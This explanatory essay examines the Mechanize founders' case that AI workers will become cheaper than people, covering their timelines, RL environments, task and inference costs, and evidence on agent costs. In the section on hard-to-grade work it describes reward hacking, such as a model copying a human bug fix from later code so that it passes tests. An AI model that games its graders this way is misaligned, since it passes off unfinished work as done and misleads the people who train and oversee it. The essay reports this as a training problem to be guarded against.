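# The Mechanize founders' case that AI labour will become cheaper than human labour

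## The founders, their company and the argument in outline

Mechanize is a San Francisco software company that Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched in April 2025 to automate all paid work. The founders argue that AI will eventually be able to do every job, that running it will cost less than paying a person, and that wages will therefore collapse in the long run while most people grow richer. Economists have asked since David Ricardo's day whether machinery can harm workers, and they usually answer that it takes over some tasks and raises demand for others. The founders' argument is about what happens when AI can do those other tasks too.

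That case is full automation, when machines can do every task that earns people a wage, including physical work and newly created tasks. A drop-in remote worker is more limited. It is an AI that can take over a whole computer-based job as a new employee would, without the firm reorganising around it. The founders compare a worker's wage with the inference cost of such a system, which is the cost of the computing needed to run a trained AI model, excluding the cost of training it.

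### The founders and their business

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and measures what models can do. Besiroglu co-founded it, and Erdil worked there as a researcher. Barnett was also a researcher there and had earlier worked as a data scientist at the forecasting site Metaculus and as a scriptwriter for Rational Animations, according to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. He set out the part of the argument about wages in an Epoch essay in January 2025, three months before Mechanize launched.

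On its website, Mechanize describes its product as RL environments, simulated workplaces where an AI model attempts a task and receives a grade. AI labs buy the environments and use the grades to train their models. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The company began, however, with software engineering, where results are easiest to grade. Its backers include Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, an anonymous digest of New York Times reporting, also names Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, as a backer.

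In its launch announcement, Mechanize measured the market by what employers already spend on wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The reasoning is that a seller of perfect substitutes for workers could compete for all of that spending. The measure is loose because, if AI labour becomes as cheap as the founders expect, employers would pay much less than $60 trillion for the same work. Revenue would come near that figure only if they bought far more work. Mechanize also supplies the labs rather than selling the labour itself.

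The launch drew attention and considerable unease. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that starting the company made sense given the founders' beliefs. He thought those beliefs were wrong, especially the belief that human-level AI is relatively far off, and he was deeply troubled by some outcomes that did not trouble them. *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, was ambivalent, arguing that automation would free people from unwanted jobs that barely pay enough to keep them coming back, but that the same people would have to live through the transition.

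In August 2026 Google was in talks to recruit part of Mechanize's team and to license its technology, under terms that would leave Mechanize free to license it to others too. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, following a report by Business Insider, valued the deal at more than $1.5 billion and reported that the money might be split among fees, salaries, founders and investors. Mechanize had raised $9.1 million that April at a valuation of $500 million, according to Ifeng's *Google reported to be poaching an AI coding team* (2026, in Chinese). The deal had closed by 12 September, according to Sina's *Google completes its talent acquisition of Mechanize* (2026, in Chinese). Besiroglu had been at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, since August, more than ten engineers had gone with him, and Guive Assadi was running what remained of Mechanize.

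The price shows that a leading lab highly values good training environments for coding. It provides very little evidence about wages, since Google could want a better coding model without accepting any of the founders' economics. The company's purpose did not change during the talks. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that Mechanize's website still listed "the full automation of valuable work across the economy" as its long-term goal.

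### The case in five premises

The founders never set out the whole case in one text. Put together from their essays and interviews, it runs as follows.

1. Firms will want AIs that replace workers, and will not settle for tools that help them.
2. Training in enough realistic environments will produce such AIs.
3. Running one will cost less than a human wage.
4. AI workers will multiply faster than the other inputs that make labour productive, such as land and equipment, so wages will fall.
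5. People will be richer anyway, because they will have income from capital and from transfers.

The first three premises, if true, explain why employers would switch to AI, but they do not show that wages would fall. That conclusion needs premise 4, which depends on full automation. As long as production needs some task that only people can do, abundant AI labour makes that task more valuable and may raise the pay for it. This is presumably what Besiroglu had in mind when he said in 2025 that wages could stay very high for a while at least. Premise 5 is a different kind of claim, because it depends on who owns the capital and what governments decide to hand out.

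### When the founders expected it

Two of the three founders gave surprisingly distant dates for people who had just started a company to automate all work. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 interview in which Patel disclosed his investment, Erdil expected a drop-in remote worker, an AI that could do "literally everything" people can do remotely, around 2045. Besiroglu told Patel to adjust that estimate by five years or by 20%. Full automation would probably take longer, because it also covers physical work.

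Their reasoning rested on a rough count. Over about ten years, the computing used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI had gained perhaps three broad abilities in that time: playing complex games, using language, and the kind of abstract reasoning needed for mathematics and coding. That is one new ability for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought computing could grow by three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable fraction of the world's output. At the old rate, that would add one more ability, or slightly more, but he could name three that might still be missing: coherence over very long tasks, the capacity to act independently, and a human-like grasp of images and sound as well as text. The weak point is the counting, because someone who sorts the same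 history into more or fewer abilities gets a different date.

Barnett was the more optimistic of the two when he and Erdil debated their timelines on Epoch's podcast in 2025. He reasoned that if AI had only three or four domains left to master, it might master them in 10 to 15 years. He also expected economic growth to pass 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, and AI to acquire the capabilities needed for 30% annual growth in a similar or shorter time. His median estimate for 30% growth itself was about 20 years or slightly more. He was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow even if an AI matched people at everything while running on about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second.

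Erdil put growth of 5% some 35 years away, and an AI able to do any remote job about 30 years away. The second figure does not fit well with the date of 2045 he gave Patel in the same year, which suggests that all of these numbers are rough. He also gave a chance of about 15% that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. In November 2023 he had estimated 40 years for remote work, but he cut this to 30 after AI's progress in mathematics and the revenue of the leading labs both exceeded his forecasts.

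He still hesitated over agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. His example was Anthropic's model Claude, which could explain how to get through a cave in the video game Pokémon Red but stayed stuck in it for 48 hours. By May 2026 Mechanize was offering a much harder test of persistence, GBA Eval. According to Ifeng, it gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance console from scratch. Such a test is only worth building for agents that can work on one task for hours. In software, at least, events since 2025 seem to fit Barnett's dates better than Erdil's. But software is also the field where work is easiest to grade, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

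### Will firms want replacements or tools?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend premise 1 with the example of cleaning a room. A company can give a human cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or it can build a robot that does the whole job. The first method needs a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The founders think the same reasoning holds for virtually every job, so they expect AI to assist workers while its abilities are limited and to replace them later.

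This is a persuasive account of what firms would like to buy, but it skips the cases in between, where one person supervises many machines. Suppose someone on $30 an hour can supervise 100 cleaning robots. Removing the supervisor saves 30 cents per robot-hour. If that person can supervise 1,000 robots, it saves only three cents. As machines improve and need less supervision, a firm saves less in wages by removing the last human. The gain from doing so stays large where there are too few people to supervise all the machines a firm could use, or where waiting for a human decision slows everything down. Those conditions probably hold in a lot of office work, but the room-cleaning example does not establish that they do.

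The essay's larger claim is that nobody can prevent full substitutes from arriving. Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree that people discover rather than design, citing simultaneous inventions as support. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies converge too. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and standing armies.

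The founders address the two best-known counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say the United States nearly gave up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price, while states kept building nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute. They accept that human cloning appears to be a case of real restraint, but argue that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive, so one generation of abstaining proves little. They conclude that attempts to stop a technology fail when it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. In their view, AI fits this rule because a country that declined to use it would soon fall far behind the others.

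This evidence does not fully support the founders' conclusion. Simultaneous discovery shows that inventions tend to appear once the groundwork exists, but not that societies must then put them to the same use, which is the subject of premise 1. The example of nuclear weapons also partly counts against the founders' case. Only nine states have them, although many more could have built them, which shows considerable control over a technology with no substitute. The founders concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". If a technology might end most people's income from work, delaying it by twenty years would matter a great deal to everyone alive during that time.

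Luke Drago, who co-wrote the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, has replied to the founders that technology can be steered. To defend this against their general rule, he would need a case in which a society steered a technology whose advantage was both quick and overwhelming, or evidence that people working with AI tools can keep most of the gains that full replacement would bring. The second looks more promising because, as in the supervisor example, if keeping the last human costs little, so does requiring firms to keep one. The founders would have to show that the human becomes a serious bottleneck, and that firms or countries without one would pull ahead fast enough to break any such requirement.

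Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher and lead author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, has objected that societies can learn to coordinate. The founders compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, but a stream cannot learn from experience. Examples of past learning are not enough to support Kulveit's objection, because rival states would have to reach an agreement, detect cheating and keep to it while the rewards for defecting grew. They would also need time to build such arrangements. Erdil's dates leave about two decades before the first drop-in remote worker, and Barnett's leave perhaps half that. The founders' claim that coordination must fail is therefore harder to defend the later they expect full automation.

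## What it costs to train an AI to do a job

The founders' second premise is that AIs will learn to do jobs if they practise in enough realistic environments. In a series of essays in 2025, they estimated how much practice this would take and what each piece of it would cost.

### Environments, tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. The model works in an environment, which determines what actions it can take and what effect they have. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. Besiroglu compared building these environments to making "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder.

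Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, give the example of a training environment that simulates the screens and data of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial traders use to look up market information. A task might be to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and the grader checks the model's figures against the correct ones. The model tries the same task many times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so labs look for tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and may discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

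### Why the founders blame the data

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) try to explain why engineers still had to watch AI coding agents closely in May 2025, when AI models already did better than most human engineers on narrow coding tasks. The agents were unreliable, handled long contexts poorly and did badly on work unlike their training tasks. The founders accept that current learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain, but they consider the failure to generalise "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They argue that text from the internet was enough to teach models language but not to make them competent agents, just as the text available in 1980 would not have been enough to train GPT-4, however much computing power its developers had.

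The founders propose that a lab first train the model on records of professionals doing the job, so that it succeeds at least occasionally, and then use reinforcement learning in environments that capture more of the job's complexity. They expect models to acquire general skills as these environments become richer and more varied, and eventually to learn from their own successes and failures at work, as people do.

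The evidence for this diagnosis is mostly historical. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil point out that AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, although training it took more computing than training GPT-3, which could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to training data. But AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself and GPT-3 by predicting the next word, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. Dataconomy quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and an investor in the environment company Prime Intellect, as "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". If he is right, labs will need both the environments and a better way of learning from them.

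In the same essay on software engineering, the founders made a forecast that can now be partly tested: AI would soon write the vast majority of code, long before most software jobs disappeared. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code and did not put programmers out of work. The founders expected engineers to spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. They thought full automation of the profession might even come after AI had taken over a large share of other white-collar work, because it would require an AI that could serve as a drop-in remote worker.

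At one leading lab, the first part of the forecast came true within about 16 months. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to JRJ's *Anthropic discloses that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions* (2026, in Chinese), which cites the company's filing for its share offering. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But Anthropic still had engineers, and it said Claude "leads" only 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The 90% and 26% figures measure different kinds of work, and both come from the company that sells Claude, but the gap is in the direction the founders predicted. Mechanize, a smaller example, tells applicants that "humans writing code is too slow", but it had a staff of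 around 35. The more distant part of the forecast, that software engineering will be among the last office jobs to disappear, remains untested.

### How much practice

Before GPT-3, developers of language models usually had to fine-tune them separately for each task. GPT-3, trained on far more text, could pick up a new task from a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict the same change for reinforcement learning (RL) once labs train models across thousands of varied environments.

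The Mechanize founders measure the amount of practice by the time a person would need to do the same tasks. By their count, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of nonstop work. The reinforcement learning (RL) stage took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Leading labs use about a thousand times more computing on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text. A lab that used that much on RL, with the same number of attempts per problem and passes through the data, would also need a thousand times as much material, or about 6,000 years of human work. The founders think 10,000 years is the right order of magnitude. They compare it to the total effort that went into the video game *GTA V* or the operating system Windows Server 2008.

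This calculation estimates how much practice a lab could give its model if it used as much computing on RL as on pretraining. It does not show that 10,000 years of practice would be enough to learn a job. The amount is also uncertain, because a lab that let its model attempt each problem more times would cover fewer problems with the same computing. The founders acknowledge that they have little data on which approach labs will take.

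They propose to get most of this material through replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software. Each task consists of a detailed specification and a finished reference program. The model writes its own version, and the grader checks whether the two behave identically. The first targets would be simple tools, such as programs that implement obscure encryption methods, followed by websites, professional software and games. Copying a program of 10,000 lines would force a model to read instructions carefully, notice its own mistakes and keep working when it might otherwise settle for something that looks good enough. The internet has plenty of software to copy, as it had plenty of text for pretraining.

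The founders admit that replication training has several limits. Writing thorough tests for each program takes a lot of engineering. Exact copying is also unusual in ordinary software work, although it does happen when a company moves an old program to a new system. More seriously, they doubt that the method will lead to full automation. A model might learn to build complex software from a precise design and still be bad at management, or at planning outside software. They hope the method will be a "bridge to the next paradigm", but they do not describe that paradigm. For most jobs, Premise 2 therefore depends on a training method that nobody had worked out when they wrote.

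The blog post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) disputes the idea of a sudden jump. It predicts that better environments will drive much of the coming progress, but argues that they already drove much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so they are part of the existing trend and no reason to expect a faster one. This is a good objection to the comparison with GPT-3. It barely weakens the case for eventual automation, because Erdil and Besiroglu already expected that to take decades.

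### The price of a task

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), estimated how much computing a lab spends on training with a single task. Their unit is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt, a price of $15 per million tokens, and 64 attempts per task:

500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

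Labs use a task in several training runs. With five uses, the computing comes to $2,400.

The 64 attempts follow DeepSeek's practice with R1, and $15 is what customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4. The number of tokens was a projection, based on the founders seeing attempts at the hardest tasks of the time average about 100,000 tokens and expecting this to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, using a task five times costs $480 in total, so they thought it already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. They predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars for each task. They reasoned that a lab that spends $2,400 on computing and only $100 on the task wastes most of the computing.

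In a discussion below *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, its author disputed the founders' inputs, objecting that the price customers pay can easily be three times what the computing costs. That correction alone would cut $2,400 to $800. Using the customer price makes sense if the lab could otherwise have sold the computing, but not if the capacity would have stood idle. The critic also thought that many tasks would be shorter, and that labs would spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing to train with them. Overall, the critic thought the founders' forecast for the average environment was too high by a factor of perhaps ten or more.

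Efficiency gains further complicate the estimate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given result falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Reaching about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. Such gains make any fixed task cheaper to train on. But labs replace the tasks their models have mastered with longer and harder ones, so the average cost per task may not fall.

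The prices labs pay are a better check. Most of the tasks that Barber and Denain's interviewees knew of cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. So about halfway through the founders' year, typical prices were still below "a few thousand dollars", though the top of the usual range was close.

Mechanize's own costs suggest that the best tasks already cost more than that. One engineer takes about a week to produce a task, and Mechanize's job advertisement *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year, which comes to roughly $6,000 in salary per task. The company would lose money selling such a task once for $2,000, although a seller can recover more by supplying the same task to several labs. Two founders of other environment companies say that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

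Labs also still use cheap tasks, though the founders expected them to move away from these. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes an automated process that filtered 450,000 code changes from GitHub down to 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. The forecast seems about right for the most elaborate handmade tasks and too high for the typical task.

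Mechanize had an obvious interest in the forecast, because it sells expensive tasks and tells its customers in the essay that buying cheap ones is a false economy. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's $2,400 figure to put market prices in perspective, so a seller's estimate now helps people judge what is expensive. On prices, Mechanize's interest is a reason to trust the interviews more than the essay. It does not weaken the founders' wider argument, because AI workers would be cheaper to train if good tasks cost less than Mechanize would like.

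### Spreading the cost

The founders' figure of 6,000 to 10,000 years of uninterrupted practice is about 53 to 88 million hours, or roughly 1.3 to 2.2 million tasks if each would take a person a 40-hour week. A million tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, and computing would add $2.4 billion on the founders' figures.

That is a huge sum for training one worker, but a lab can copy the result. Mercor (2025), a company that sells expert-made training data, gives the example of tax returns. Filing them is a variable cost, which people and businesses pay for every return, while teaching a model to file them is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many it files. Spread over 10,000 copies of an AI worker, $2 billion comes to $200,000 each, and over ten million copies it comes to $200. Running the copies is a separate cost that grows with their number. For comparison, American employers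 pay about $2 billion in wages every hour, counting nights and weekends, if the annual total is the $18 trillion that Mechanize cites.

The fixed cost recurs, however, because a lab has to keep buying new tasks to keep improving its models. The blogger andersonbcdefg argues in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that once models have a skill, the environments that teach it lose nearly all their value. Spending has so far been modest. The investor Wing estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, although Barber and Denain cite a report that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year.

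How far skills carry over from one job to another matters more than the price of a training task. If they did not carry over at all, and each of a thousand occupations needed its own $2 billion of training tasks, the total would be $2 trillion, about a ninth of what American employers pay in wages each year. In an occupation with a million workers, the $2 billion would come to $2,000 per worker, which an employer would recover quickly. In one with 10,000 workers, it would come to $200,000 per worker, and automating the occupation might not be worth the money for years. The founders' argument works for small occupations mainly if, as they predict, varied training produces general skills.

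### Work that is hard to grade

Kevin Roose of the New York Times doubted that the method would work, "especially for nontechnical jobs where success and failure aren't as easily measured" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). In a post reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy argues more generally that AI can practise a job if someone can restart the situation, run many attempts cheaply and score each one automatically. Repairing a program meets all three conditions, but arguing a case in court meets none unless someone builds a convincing simulation of the court.

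The founders concede much of this. They write in *Sweatshop data is over* that a simple scoring script cannot measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Even in software, they find it hard to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who does not know exactly what he wants. They propose building better simulations with the help of experts. Mechanize combines automatic tests with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second AI model applies to the work. This makes it possible to grade work with no single right answer, but the company admits that such a grader can give different scores to the same work. The company also does not explain how anyone would check the grader's judgement in a field where experts disagree.

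Physical work also raises the cost of training. Kourabi and Patel note that a biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $64,000, compared with the founders' $480 for a task on a computer. Full automation includes work in laboratories and on building sites, so the founders' estimates cover only part of its cost.

Even where a task can be graded, a model can get a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may look up later versions of the program and copy the fix that human programmers made. The copied fix passes the tests, so training reinforces searching for the answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less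 prone to it over the previous year.

Graders can also score work too low. In one of Mechanize's examples, a model saved its work to its own copy of a project because the instructions were ambiguous. The grader checked only the original and gave the model a zero. Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time on a task finding and fixing such faults. This supports the founders' claim that good tasks are expensive, but it also makes it doubtful that anyone could produce a million of them quickly.

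The founders conclude that AI training now needs full-time specialists instead of large numbers of contractors on a few dollars an hour. Billy Perrigo (2025), in TIME's *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, agrees that the large sums now go to expert data, but denies that the low-paid work has gone. Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful content. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him, without giving figures, that their numbers were growing and that many now check whether AI models work as intended. If she is right, part of the human labour behind AI is not a fixed cost, because companies have to keep paying people to check the models after training ends.

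## What it costs to run an AI worker

A lab can spread the cost of training over millions of copies of a model, but every copy needs a chip and electricity to run. The founders' third premise is that this running cost will be lower than a human wage. They support this mainly with a short calculation Besiroglu made in the April 2025 interview.

### The payback calculation

Besiroglu told Patel that the human brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, though he called the figure "a bit unclear". The H100, a chip that data centres use for AI, performs roughly as many and costs about $30,000. If it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year:

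$30,000 ÷ $100,000 a year = 0.3 years

$30,000 ÷ $50,000 a year = 0.6 years

On these figures, the chip earns back its purchase price in four to seven months. Besiroglu gave a rougher estimate of about a year, which leaves some room for other costs.

An owner who spends each chip's earnings on another chip has two chips after a year, four after two years and eight after three. He argued that once AI workers produced most of the economy's output, the economy would also double about once a year, compared with every 23 years at 3% growth.

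This step holds only if owners reinvest nearly everything their AI workers earn and chip makers meet the demand without raising prices. In November 2026 demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Besiroglu offered the estimate partly as a challenge to economists who expect bottlenecks to slow growth. He wanted them to say whether doubling would then take two years or five. Premise 3 does not depend on their answer, because AI workers could be cheaper than people even if the economy grew slowly.

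### Changing the assumptions

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters most, because published figures differ by several orders of magnitude. At 10^17 FLOP per second, the same worker would need 100 chips, which cost $3 million in total. Working hours also matter, because a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year and a chip can run for all 8,760. If there is enough work, the chip could bring in more than four times the employee's wage.

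| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | Price of chips | Payback at 2,000 hours a year | Payback at 8,760 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $30,000 | 4–7 months | 1–2 months |
| 10^16 | $300,000 | 3–6 years | 8–16 months |
| 10^17 | $3 million | 30–60 years | 7–14 years |

If chips last five years and never stand idle, the hardware costs 68 cents an hour in the first case, $6.80 in the second and $68 in the third. The wage is $25 to $50 an hour. Premise 3 therefore still holds if the brain figure is too low by a factor of 10, but at 2025 chip prices it fails if the figure is too low by a factor of 100.

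The brain is also only a stand-in for competent software, which could need much more or much less computing. How much work a chip can do depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Power and hosting change the result much less. An H100 draws about 700 watts. Doubling that to cover cooling and the rest of the server gives about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly $1,200 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the server, network and building doubled the upfront cost to $60,000, an AI worker earning $50,000 a year would repay it in about 15 months.

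The assumption of a fixed wage is harder to defend. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If that many agents competed for the same jobs, each might earn less than $50,000 a year. An agent earning $10,000 a year would take three years to repay the price of a $30,000 chip. The founders expect wages to fall as AI workers multiply, so the one-year payback is more realistic for the first AI workers than for those added later.

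The whole calculation depends on software that does not yet exist. Erdil said in the interview that the chip must "run the software of the human brain". Besiroglu accepted that an AI better than people at everything might not speed up growth at all if it were very expensive or very slow. By November 2026 the best models were close to the required ability in some kinds of work. The business professor Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But Mollick (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, and that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

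### Retries and supervision

An AI that often fails costs more than its computing, because someone has to find the failures and have the work done again. Suppose each attempt costs *c* to run and *r* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get a success, so an accepted result costs

(*c* + *r*) ÷ *p*

*Cost-of-Pass*, a 2025 framework for comparing language models, divides the computing cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. The cost of checking should be included too. Suppose a task would cost $120 if a person did it, and each AI attempt costs $5 in computing and $15 to check, which pays for seven and a half minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. If half the attempts succeed, an accepted result costs $40. If one in ten succeeds, it costs $200, and the person is cheaper. The AI and the person cost the same when one attempt in six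 succeeds.

Cheaper computing has a limited effect because the firm must still pay to check the AI's work. If inference were free and half of the AI's attempts succeeded, each accepted result would still cost $30, all of it for checking. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, each accepted result would cost $150, and the firm should hire the person instead.

The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, but a model that fails a task once may fail it every time. A firm can instead let the AI try once and give the failures to a person. At a success rate of one half, that costs $20 for the attempt and check plus an average of $60 for human work, or $80. Like retrying, this saves money when the success rate is above one in six. Neither calculation includes the cost of mistakes that the checker misses. If one accepted result in a hundred contained an error that cost $10,000 to fix,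 the average cost would rise by $100, more than the $80 saved by retrying.

Long tasks make the problem worse. *Agent economics*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's idea that agents have a half-life, the task length at which they succeed half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent with a two-hour half-life completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Its cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it.

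For example, suppose the agent's computing costs $4 for each hour of human work it attempts, and a person costs $120 an hour. Ignoring the cost of checks, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 4.9 half-lives, or ten hours. Making the computing 13 times cheaper would raise that limit to about 17 hours, while doubling the half-life would raise it to about 20. A later version of the model, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, allows the risk of failure to change during a task, which makes costs rise less steeply, and concludes that human verification is the main cost of complex work. Firms can also reduce the cost of failures by checking long projects in stages and redoing only the stage that failed, though they then pay for more checks.

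The founders reply that a true drop-in worker would not need special arrangements. Erdil told Patel that companies already know how to bring in new people, and that even in a very difficult job a new employee may take only six months to become productive. He thought current AI had a limited effect partly because firms had to reorganise their work around it, which they would not have to do for a drop-in worker.

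This is a fair point about the comparison, because people also make mistakes and need managers. If an AI were as reliable as an employee, it would need no more checking than the employee does, and firms would only have to compare the cost of computing with the wage. AI workers might also be cheaper to introduce. Patel suggested in the interview that firms could copy an AI together with everything it had learned on the job. If its first six months cost a firm $50,000 and the firm then made 1,000 copies, that would be $50 per copy. But the reply depends on defining the drop-in worker as an AI without today's faults. It also requires an AI that keeps learning at work, an ability that *Agent economics* identifies as missing.

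### What agents have cost so far

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures how long a task, timed by how long people take to do it, an agent can complete half the time. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used one of METR's charts to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they were most economical, agents cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (OpenAI's o3). They cost far more near the limit of their ability, where o3 reached $350. GPT-5 rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as agents took on longer tasks. He also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

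A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, used METR's data on individual runs to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that successful runs near the limit of a model's ability cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend from one leading model to the next. It attributes the disagreement to Ord's method. He divided the budget allowed for each task by the length of task the agent could complete half the time, but an agent needs a large budget only for the few much longer tasks it also solves. GPT-5's median cost for successful tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of over $10.

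The reply measures computing cost better because it uses what each run consumed. It probably still understates the agents' cost somewhat, because they may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap to run. A larger problem is that it leaves out the cost of human checking. At 3% of the human cost, the computing for a one-hour task comes to $3.60. If half the attempts succeed and each takes $15 to check, an accepted result costs about $37, four-fifths of it for checking. That is still well below the $120 a human would cost. In software, then, the evidence favours the founders' case wherever a person can check the work quickly.

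A program with good automatic tests needs hardly any human checking. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI, models rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code, much like the replication training that Mechanize proposed. The hardest tasks would take an engineer weeks to months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. At $120 an hour, $2,600 would pay for less than 22 hours of an engineer's time. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks.

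But larger budgets do not always favour the AI. METR has also developed an "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which people give better value than agents. This spending includes human labour, computing for experiments and the cost of running the agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the measure's first use, on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. In METR's earlier tests, agents beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as tasks became harder and budgets grew.

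Outside software, agents do much worse. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests them on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

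The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. A client who lets an AI try first and hires a freelancer if it fails saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the AI's success rate times $600. That limit was $15 in October 2025 and about $95 with Fable 5. The testers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, which they expected most runs to stay below, so its typical cost could be above or below $95 even before the cost of checking the work.

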